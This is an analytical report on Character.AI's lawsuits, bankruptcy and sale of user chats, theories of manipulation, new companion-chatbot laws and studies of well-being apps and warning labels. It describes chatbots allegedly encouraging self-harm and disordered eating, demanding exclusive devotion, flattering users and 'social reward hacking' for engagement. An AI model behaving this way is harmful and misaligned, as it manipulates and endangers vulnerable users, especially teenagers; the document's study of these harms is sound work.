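Researchers could use Character.AI's age limit to study how open-ended chat affects teenagers without assigning anyone to use it or stop using it. They could compare users who were just under 18 when open-ended chat ended for minors with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Users who lied about their age would make the comparison less reliable, and the result would apply to 17-year-olds but not to 13-year-olds.

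## Character.AI: its design, its users and the court record

Character.AI, whose age limit could make that comparison possible, has an unusually full public record. Families and a state government have sued the company behind it, which has since gone bankrupt. Much of the record consists of accusations that no court has tested, but it also includes the company's own statements and dates that help show what the company knew and when.

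### How the platform works

Character Technologies opened Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and released phone apps in May 2023. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that accuses the company of endangering children, describes how the service works. Anyone can create a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue, which form its "definition". When a user sends a message, the company's language model predicts what that character would say next, based on the definition and the chat so far. By August 2025 the platform reportedly had more than 100 million characters, some made by the company.

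The creator of a character controls its definition, while the company controls the model that all the characters share. A trait that appears in one character could come from either, but if it appears in every character, whatever their definitions, it more likely comes from the company's model or its hidden instructions. The company was therefore better placed than any creator to explain the jealousy that the 13-year-old on Discord complained of seeing in every character.

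A $9.99-a-month subscription, c.ai+, gives characters a better memory and lets users steer the tone and length of replies. Users have been able to talk to characters aloud since June 2024. Kentucky alleges that the company used people's chats to fine-tune its model without their consent. That allegation doesn't cover which replies the training rewarded, so it doesn't show that Character.AI trained for longer conversations, as Chai did.

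Filters are supposed to stop banned content, and since October 2024 certain phrases about suicide or self-harm have triggered a pop-up with a helpline. The app also notifies users when they have been on it for an hour. Other notifications encourage more use, such as the reproachful one that Chen and Hiniker's participant received while visiting her boyfriend.

The complaint cites over 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. That is about 100 minutes per user, or a little over three minutes a day. The average combines people who try the app once with people who use it for hours every night, so it is a poor guide to how much the second group uses it.

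In a study of nearly 1,500 popular characters, about 63% were romantic or intimate. This finding and the chats that adult users donated to Zhang and colleagues both suggest that many users want romance, although a character's popularity also depends on what the platform shows people.

### The Garcia lawsuit and its settlement

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death by suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's summary of the lawsuit, Sewell's parents noticed that he had become withdrawn within a month or two of starting to use Character.AI. He had sexual conversations with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. One chatbot allegedly urged him to be involved only with it, and echoed his suicidal thoughts when he expressed them. He wrote in his journal that he felt he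 had fallen in love with a character and could not go a day without it.

Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Google had licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders, former Google engineers. A Google spokesman told Reuters that Google played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

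The case was settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. The lawsuit alleges that his mental health declined and he was diagnosed with anxiety after he started using the app. That order of events fits the accusation, but his mental health might already have been getting worse when he turned to the chatbot.

The settlement also left unresolved whether the chatbot's demand for exclusive devotion came from the character's definition or from the model's training. Sewell was also playing a part, under an invented name from the same fictional family, and lovers who demand exclusive devotion are common in romantic fiction. A trial might have produced the records needed to identify the source of the demand and tested Google's account of its role.

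### Safety changes and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced safety measures on the day Garcia filed her lawsuit. They included the helpline pop-up, the notice after an hour, a clearer reminder that characters are not real people, and changes meant to make the model for minors less likely to produce sexual or otherwise sensitive content. In December 2024, the company limited minors to characters that its safety team had reviewed and stopped them from creating public ones. In March 2025, it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent with each character, but not of what they discussed.

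The largest change came in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative in many respects than its competitors' measures, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Minors could still use other features, such as Stories, in which they set up a scene between characters.

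Some young users apparently responded by lying about their age. Until late 2025 the company relied on the birth date users entered, and Kentucky alleges that even after the company introduced age checks, children could still access open-ended chat by giving a false date. Researchers working with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* also logged in with a fake age after the company announced the changes. This evidence doesn't show how many teenagers stayed, left or moved to another app. Some probably found the change painful, since much smaller updates had distressed teenagers in the Drexel study.

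### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, was the first by a US state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Filed on 8 January 2026, it accuses them of misleading the public about the app's safety and of knowingly releasing a dangerous product. The state also describes the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023 after telling a chatbot that she intended to. *60 Minutes* counted 55 messages in which she said so and reported that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. Her parents sued in September 2025.

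The state blacked out many of the details at first and filed an unredacted version in October 2026. Horwitz describes three examples from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance, and it recommended dangerous weight loss. Another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In the third, a user told the company's help centre in March that a chatbot had told them to kill themselves.

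The chats are disturbing, but it is not clear how they came about. They may have involved ordinary users, people testing the app, or role-play that had become dark. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not get the chatbots to behave this way in October 2026. The company had added more safeguards by then, so his failure is little evidence of how they behaved in 2025. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the new details. It has said that it prioritises users' safety.

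Kentucky argues that the founders knew of the danger before the launch, citing their time at Google. Both had worked on LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, and co-wrote a February 2022 paper that set safety objectives for it. In June 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that LaMDA seemed sentient. Kentucky alleges that Google then decided against releasing it, and that the founders left "despite that knowledge" to start their own company. But the complaint also says that they founded the company in 2021, so they could not have known of the June 2022 controversy when they left. They could have known of it by the time they released Character.AI in September 2022, which matters more to the state's argument.

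The state also alleges, without giving a source for the quotation, that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". It does quote an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that "large companies have concerns around launching products that can say anything" and described the decision as weighing risk against gain. The interview suggests that he knew a chatbot might say something harmful or embarrassing. It is weaker evidence that he expected teenagers to become attached to one or foresaw one encouraging self-harm.

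### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

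Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up the day before Character.AI selected it, made an initial bid of $10 million for the platform, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The company, which is owned by the venture fund Octave Fund I, won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

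The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that it would hand over private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, without effective limits on how the buyer could use the chats. They also said that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data. The contract the two companies signed on 16 November required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent", according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The order would also have to free the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations.

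Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The company said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts of under-18s or the associated data. It also said the buyer was committed to its safety and privacy standards.

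Excluding minors' accounts addresses only part of the objection. The states had specifically mentioned chats people wrote as minors, and someone who was 16 in 2023 now has an adult's account. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false birth date. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the court had not ruled on the sale, which it is due to consider on 7 and 8 December.

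The sale could also change how the platform influences people. Years of users' private disclosures could help a new owner's model identify susceptible users, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. The new owner may also have different aims. In October, 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). After so many warnings, an owner who restored open-ended chat for minors could hardly claim not to have foreseen its effects on them.

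### Whose aims the record supports

The table sorts the main features and alleged harms by the best evidence for each. "Document" means something the company published, "finding" means a research result, and "allegation" means a claim in a lawsuit. No court has ruled on intention for any item in the table.

| Feature or alleged harm | Best evidence | The company | Creators and users |
|---|---|---|---|
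| Characters that talk like real people | Document | Intended | Usually intended |
| Belief that a human is typing | Document | Foreseen side effect | Unclear |
| Romance in characters written for it | Finding | At least foreseen | Intended |
| Romance that nobody asked for | Finding | Side effect, probably foreseen | Not intended |
| Reliance on "therapist" characters | Document | Foreseen side effect | Some creators may have intended it |
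| Encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating | Allegation | Side effect, with the general risk foreseen by early 2024 | Perhaps intended by a few creators |
| Attachment as a means of keeping users | Allegation | Unproven | Some users want attachment for its own sake |
| Withdrawal from family and friends | Allegation | Unclear | Unclear |

**Human-like talk.** Kentucky quotes the company as promising that "Characters are good at pretending to be real" and calls this marketing. The line comes from a help page for users who wonder whether a real person is behind the keyboard. The page is good evidence that the company wanted characters to imitate people. It also shows that the company knew some users mistook the characters for humans, but not that it wanted them to. The state's claim that the design "intentionally deceives" users rests partly on app reviews, which can show only that people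 were confused.

**Attachment and engagement.** The lawsuit's central accusation is that the company built characters to create emotional bonds and so keep children on the app. It quotes a statement that the chatbots are "designed to create emotional bonds with users", but that statement comes from Common Sense Media's risk assessment, not from the company. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said in August 2025 that the goal was "an engaging space that fosters creativity". This is evidence that the company wanted people to use the app, as almost any entertainment company would, but not that it used attachment to achieve this.

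The state also cites characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey* as evidence that the company set out to attract children. It says that both the company and its users made characters, but does not say who made these, which account records would probably show. The *Bluey* character would be strong evidence for the state's claim if staff made it, but if a user did, the company may only have failed to remove it.

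In a January 2023 interview, Shazeer predicted that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed", so he expected it to change how vulnerable people felt, and for the better. But in the same interview he described the fun of the work as being able to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". A founder with that attitude may have no particular influence in mind, in which case many later effects would be side effects, though not necessarily unforeseeable ones.

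**Characters that pose as therapists.** In December 2024, Character.AI strengthened its warnings on characters with names such as "psychologist" or "doctor", telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. The company must have recognised that some users might do so, but it kept the characters. Of the company's decisions in the record, this one best fits the definition of a foreseen side effect. The people who created these characters probably had varied aims. Some may have wanted to comfort people, and others may have wanted someone to talk to.

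**Self-harm.** Nothing in the record suggests that the company wanted chatbots to encourage self-harm. By early 2024, the company stated on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others" and banned content that glorified self-harm. Those rules are evidence that the company did not intend the harm but did foresee it, since it had to think of the danger to forbid it. The October 2024 pop-up suggests that the company also knew some users expressed suicidal thoughts.

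Juliana Peralta died before any of these dates. Whether the company foresaw the risk in 2023 depends on what the founders had learned at Google and on what staff saw in the app's first year. The company's servers must have held her messages, but that does not mean anyone read them. The later pop-up worked by recognising certain phrases, which suggests that the company could have looked for such phrases earlier.

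The evidence is more specific from March 2025, because by then the help centre had received a report of a chatbot telling a user to kill themselves. It sent an automated reply promising to look into it. If an employee read the report, the company knew that its safeguards were still failing. The data for sale also includes what Hong describes as internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. If the scores measured distress, rather than spam or rule-breaking, they would show that the company could identify some of its most vulnerable users.

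A few creators may have intended the harm. In 2024, a reporter for the news site Futurism, using an account that gave her age as 16, found a "pro-anorexia" character that encouraged severe dieting. It was one of several, with tens of thousands of interactions, and a warning appeared only after the harmful advice. A creator who writes such a character presumably wants it to behave that way, even if the company forbids it. The transcripts in Kentucky's complaint could also come from characters written to cause harm, or the model could have produced them from an ordinary character definition.

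**Withdrawal from other people.** The Garcia lawsuit cites a chatbot's demand for exclusivity as evidence that the company's design isolated Sewell from his family. Running the character with and without its definition would help show whether the demand came from whoever wrote the definition. This test is possible only if someone kept the model the company was using at the time, and Character.AI's models are among the assets that Smirks and Pangs is buying.

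## Whether intention matters for blame and for the law

There is clearer evidence of what Character.AI knew than of what it intended. Whether knowledge is enough for blame depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can manipulate others without trying to.

A chatbot might learn from users' ratings to flatter them, without anyone instructing it to. A user who was unsure whether she had treated her sister fairly might then become certain that she had, even though nobody at the company wanted her to think so.

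### Three accounts of manipulation

The traditional view is that manipulation requires an aim. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards they should meet, such as that beliefs should fit the evidence. On this view, the developer in the example did not manipulate the user, because it was trying to earn good ratings. It would start to manipulate users if staff discovered the flattery and kept it because making users feel they were right brought them back.

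This view fits ordinary speech, in which "you manipulated me" is an accusation about motive. But it has the awkward implication that two users could have the same conversation with two companies' chatbots and only one company would have manipulated its user, because of an internal decision she knew nothing about. A defender of the view can accept this, since someone who trips and knocks a stranger over has not pushed him, even if the tripper was careless and the bruise is the same.

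Michael Klenk gives a less demanding account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. A manipulator must intend to influence someone but need not intend to mislead her, as long as he does not choose his method because it would show her the reasons she has. On this account the developer probably did manipulate the user, because it wanted people to like the replies and chose a reward that scored a compliment as highly as a good argument. This is less clear if the developer also rewarded accuracy. OpenAI was rewarding correctness as well as approval before its sycophantic update of April 2025, so it was not simply indifferent to users' reasons.

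Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. A café that plays soft music to make customers linger also influences them without caring about their reasons, and few people would call that manipulation. One reply is that the café does manipulate its customers, but too mildly to matter.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, apply the question to the AI system itself and divide it into four:

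- **Incentive:** would influencing people in this way earn the system a higher reward?
- **Intent:** does the system behave as though it were pursuing that influence?
- **Covertness:** are people unaware of the influence?
- **Harm:** does it leave them worse off?

The flattering chatbot clearly had an incentive. Testing for intent, in this behavioural sense, requires comparing how the model treats different users. If it flatters everyone, it may only have learned a habit. If it flatters the users who reward flattery and is frank with the rest, it behaves much more like a system pursuing approval. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target harmful advice in this way. The influence is only partly covert, because a user may recognise a compliment without knowing that training selected it. Whether the flattery harms the woman in this case depends on what she does about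 her sister.

This approach lets researchers study a model without first settling whether it has a mind. But it sets no threshold for how much of each element counts as manipulation, and a high score for the model's intent would give no information about the company's intent. Klenk's account is more useful for judging a company, because people choose the reward and can do so carelessly.

### Responsibility without intention

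A company can also be to blame for harm that involved no manipulation. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that chatbot companies can be responsible for harm that nobody intended or could fully predict. They start from a modest duty of care, which is to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. Responsibility then depends on whether the company could foresee the harm and had enough control to prevent it.

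Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games, since users often treat a companion as a fictional character they pretend is real. A novelist controls every word but cannot watch people read the book or change it once they have it. A chatbot company controls each sentence far less, but Voinea and colleagues conclude that it bears more responsibility than the novelist, because it can monitor conversations and change the product at any time. For example, when Replika learned that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it restricted erotic role-play.

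The argument also helps divide responsibility among parties. A firm that releases a model for anyone to download cannot monitor or recall every copy, so most of the continuing duty would fall on the app company that runs a copy. Someone who writes a character can edit its description but usually cannot read other people's chats with it.

The best objection is that a company monitoring chats can see what users type but not what happens to them. A woman who feels better after every chat but sees her friends less each month may never write anything alarming. Even when a user writes about a crisis, it can be hard to recognise, because teenagers also write tragic scenes for fun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and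 wrongly flag 999. Closer monitoring would also mean reading more of what people confide.

Voinea and colleagues concede that monitoring tools misread sarcasm and context, and that some risks are unpredictable, but they argue that a company need not identify who will be harmed if it can foresee the type of harm. This argument is convincing when a precaution is inexpensive and protects everyone, such as testing for sycophancy before a release. It is weaker for slow effects on loneliness, because researchers do not yet know which designs are harmful.

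They go further and claim that companies deliberately blur fiction and reality, which they infer partly from commercial incentives. Incentives do not prove intent, but the argument does not depend on this claim, because the duty of care applies even if the blurring is unintentional.

### What the law asks about a company's state of mind

Negligence law resembles this duty of care. The standard is what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done, so negligence can cover even side effects that the company did not foresee. A developer that never tested for flattery may be honestly surprised by it and still be negligent. Surprise has been a poor excuse since OpenAI publicly described its own failure in 2025.

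Under a common American test for product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Singh and colleagues' finding that some companies' models encourage attachment much less than others would help a claimant show that alternatives exist. In the European Union, a new directive covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants there do not have to prove fault, but they must still show that a defect caused the damage, which is often the hardest part of a case about a companion chatbot.

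Consumer protection law mostly disregards motive. Under US federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. If the company with the flattering chatbot advertised honest advice, the advertisement could be deceptive even though the flattery was a side effect.

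The EU's AI Act considers both purpose and effect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The provider need not have intended that harm. The European Commission's guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without its provider intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude a model that learned to flatter by accident. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most flattery anyway.

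Intention matters most when a court decides how severely to punish. California allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Arizona's consumer fraud law reserves certain penalties for wilful violations, but counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was of a prohibited kind. A company can therefore be punished as if it had acted deliberately when it caused a side effect that it foresaw or, in Arizona, should have recognised.

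### The federal inquiry and the lawsuits against OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to describe how they test for harm, limit children's use and warn users and parents. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they approve characters. Their answers could show what the companies knew and wanted, which audits of chatbots cannot. The inquiry is a study and involves no accusation of lawbreaking. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, lists the orders in its August survey of investigations but reports no findings from them.

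Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They present its sycophancy and its imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependence.

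The states may not need to prove that motive for their main accusation, which depends on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. Sycophancy could help show that they were, whatever caused it. Motive would matter more for penalties. OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update helps both sides, because the company describes the flattery as a side effect but admits that staff had already discussed the risk.

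The states are seeking civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that no system can be perfect, and that rules should cover the whole industry. This defence is stronger against the charge of carelessness than against the charge of deception, because good safeguards today do not show that earlier claims were accurate. The states' allegations remain untested.

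OpenAI may have fewer legal protections than social media companies had. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model rather than from users.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

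Sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, while Congress had passed none. New York and California have since added stricter ones. The table compares both states' laws with a Chinese draft.

| Law | Status | Main requirements | Where state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | In force | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No need to show that the company wanted harm |
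| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A self-harm protocol for all users; AI disclosures, break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors | Duties to minors apply if the company knows their age |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; main duties start 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits and measures against 14 kinds of behaviour towards minors | Higher penalties for intentional violations |
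| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | A ban on 12 "unsafe" features for minors | No proof of intention needed |
| China's draft rules | Published December 2025 | Limits on what designers may aim at; reminders after two hours of continuous use | Applies directly to design goals |

SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*, 2025). They do not have to show that the company meant to hurt them. JCOTS notes that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers weakened the bill at the industry's request, for example by exempting some smart speakers and video games.

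SB 1119 goes much further for children. Its name, Adam's Law, commemorates Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or giving praise out of proportion to the context. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send notifications, and a child may use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. (Sixteen- and 17-year-olds may have memory by default if the company adds effective safeguards.)

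The duty to take reasonable measures resembles a negligence standard. A company whose model learned to flatter children could defend itself by showing that it had tested for flattery and tried to remove it. A company without such a test, like OpenAI in April 2025, would find it difficult to make that defense. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a violation affecting 1,000 children could cost up to $5 million if negligent or $15 million if intentional. The law does not define "intentional". If the term covers a company that knew about the flattery and left it alone, many foreseen side effects would carry the higher penalty.

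Lawmakers also removed two provisions from earlier versions of the bill: a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and an explicit right for families to seek punitive damages. OpenAI supported the final law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

New York's new law has no defence of reasonable effort. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans features that produce "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors, suggest that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user, or express personal opinions. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow uses such as customer service, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The act does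 not specify how to count violations, but if every flattering reply counted as one, 1,000 such replies could cost a company $25 million. Purpose matters mainly when companies structure themselves to avoid paying, because a court can then hold affiliated firms jointly liable.

The Chinese draft, by contrast, forbids providers of human-like AI from designing it with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A company that wrote "make users dependent" into its plans would break this rule even before anyone used the product. A company whose model learned from ratings to make users dependent might not break it, though the draft's other duties, such as the reminders, would still apply. The final rules may differ.

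### Purpose, behaviour or effect

The case for rules based on purpose is that they condemn the clearest wrong while allowing for honest mistakes and for warmth that happens to make some people sad when it ends. But most evidence of purpose is inside the company, and a company can avoid creating it. A rule against intentionally making users feel guilty will not cover a chatbot that pleads with them to stay if its managers looked only at session length.

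Rules based on effects would cover that chatbot, since the user feels the same guilt whatever the managers intended. But JCOTS finds little population-level evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm, so violations would be hard to prove, and a company could not easily tell before a release whether it was complying.

New York's ban and California's list avoid both problems by regulating what the chatbot does. A prosecutor need not show that anyone wanted a child to become attached, or that any child became attached, though families who sue in California must show actual harm. Regulators can send a chatbot test messages and read the replies. But the results can depend heavily on who or what scores the replies, as they did in Singh and colleagues' test.

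Rules about behaviour can also prohibit harmless things. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Before the law passed, an industry association called its definitions vague and subjective, and warned that they would discourage beneficial AI for young people (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*). The association represents technology companies, but the law's text gives its complaint some support. New York bars a chatbot from using health or personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier, so a general-purpose assistant could not remember from one day to the next that a pupil has dyslexia.

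A sensible approach is to base any requirement to change a product on behaviour and foreseeable harm, and the severity of punishment on the company's knowledge and intention. California's law comes closest to this. It covers unplanned influence without treating a careful company like one that set out to make children dependent.

Free speech protections may limit all such rules in the United States. JCOTS reports an unresolved debate over whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and whether users have a right to receive it. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Garcia case against Character.AI declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage. If later courts protect it, New York's ban on opinions and flattery would be vulnerable. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies behind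 it showed only correlation. Much of the evidence on teenagers and companion chatbots is also correlational.

Purpose could then matter more, because American courts are often reluctant to punish speech without considering the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must show at least that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening.

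Rules about time limits and notifications are probably safer because they do not depend on what the chatbot says. JCOTS therefore advises lawmakers to target design features rather than content. But a language model's design largely consists of how it uses words, so a rule about design can also restrict content. For example, JCOTS itself proposes a default model with limited sycophancy, which would restrict what the chatbot says.

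Many adults want the behaviour that these laws forbid for children. Someone who writes a jealous boyfriend character for a romance has chosen to feel some discomfort. New York leaves that choice to adults but requires companies to check users' ages first, with at least one method that either needs no government identification or preserves anonymity. JCOTS would have every chatbot start with limited flattery and no romance, and let users turn on more flattery or romance through an account.

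Letting adults opt in to a romantic character respects their wishes, but adults who opt in have not agreed to everything the character may do to keep the conversation going. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots suggests that the wishes themselves can also change. A choice made on the first day is therefore better evidence of what someone wanted before the chatbot influenced them than one made after months of use.

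## Designs meant to protect or benefit users

Companies can benefit users by deliberately changing how they feel, as the well-being app Flourish aims to do. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they are, discusses their answer and suggests an activity, such as a breathing exercise or complimenting someone. The app also awards badges, counts streaks and sends optional reminders. Companion apps use similar features to hold users' attention, but Flourish uses them partly to encourage users to do things outside the app.

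### A trial of the Flourish app

In a six-week trial, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the Flourish app or go on a waiting list. The researchers asked the first group to use the app at least two days a week. According to the paper, students reported using it an average of 3.49 days a week. But the paper's figures for each two-week period (5.9, 4.6 and 5.5 days) average about 2.6 days a week, and only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout.

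By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive mood than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term. It fell faster with the app, by 0.05 points every two weeks on a short questionnaire, a standardised effect of only 0.03. The app had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

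Students on the waiting list got no substitute, so any benefit could have come from Sunnie, the exercises, or students' expectation that a well-being app would help. The researchers tested eight main outcomes, and none of the differences in trend would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests, though the difference in mood at week six probably would.

Two of the six authors work for Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He was also first author on the farewell audit in which Flourish was the only app without manipulative replies. The authors who collected the data on the three campuses declared no conflicts of interest.

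### Socioaffective alignment

Flourish's makers decided in advance what would count as an improvement. Deciding this in advance is harder for a companion with no set programme, because users' ideas of what is good for them may change as they use it.

Kirk and colleagues propose judging companion chatbots by their *socioaffective alignment*, meaning how well a chatbot serves a person's goals given that the two influence each other. Because the chatbot can change how a user judges what she gets, her satisfaction is not an independent check on whether it serves her. Kirk and colleagues use the term *social reward hacking* for cases in which an AI system uses social cues to influence a user in ways that earn it short-term reward, such as longer conversations, but harm her well-being. They consider this perhaps most worrying when nobody intends it.

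The paper identifies three conflicts within the user. Suppose a woman asks her companion chatbot every evening to reassure her about a quarrel with her sister. The first conflict is between her present and future well-being, because comfort would help her tonight but a push to ring her sister might help her more next year. The second concerns her autonomy. If she decides after some months that she no longer wants a reconciliation, it may be unclear whether the decision is really her own. The third is between the chatbot's company and her human bonds, because the chatbot may relieve her loneliness while its constant patience makes her family seem like hard work.

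Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard to distinguish a legitimate change in preferences from undue influence. Friends also change what people want. As one test, they suggest asking whether users would endorse the influence on reflection if they knew about it. This test works well for hidden tactics, since few people would approve of a chatbot that made them feel guilty for going to bed, but less well for slow changes, because the chatbot has already changed the person who is reflecting.

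Other people may also disagree with the user about what is good for her. *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* (Shi, 2026) considers older adults who use companion chatbots. The user may want comfort, her family may want her to see more people, and the designers may want high satisfaction scores and returning customers. Shi argues that preferences people form when they have few alternatives cannot count as freely chosen. Taken far enough, this argument would let relatives overrule a widow because she has few friends. Shi accepts that deferring to families can damage users' dignity.

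Shi proposes a compromise called *bounded alignment*, in which a companion gives real support but has deliberate limits, such as not being available at all hours. However, Shi also says that companions are most valuable when human support is out of reach, including late at night. A limit on hours would therefore need to keep the companion available when some users have nobody else.

### Telling users what they are talking to

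Some laws require companies to remind users that a chatbot is not human. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such a label on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

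Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. Both reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, although the results do not rule out a small reduction in how right they felt, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

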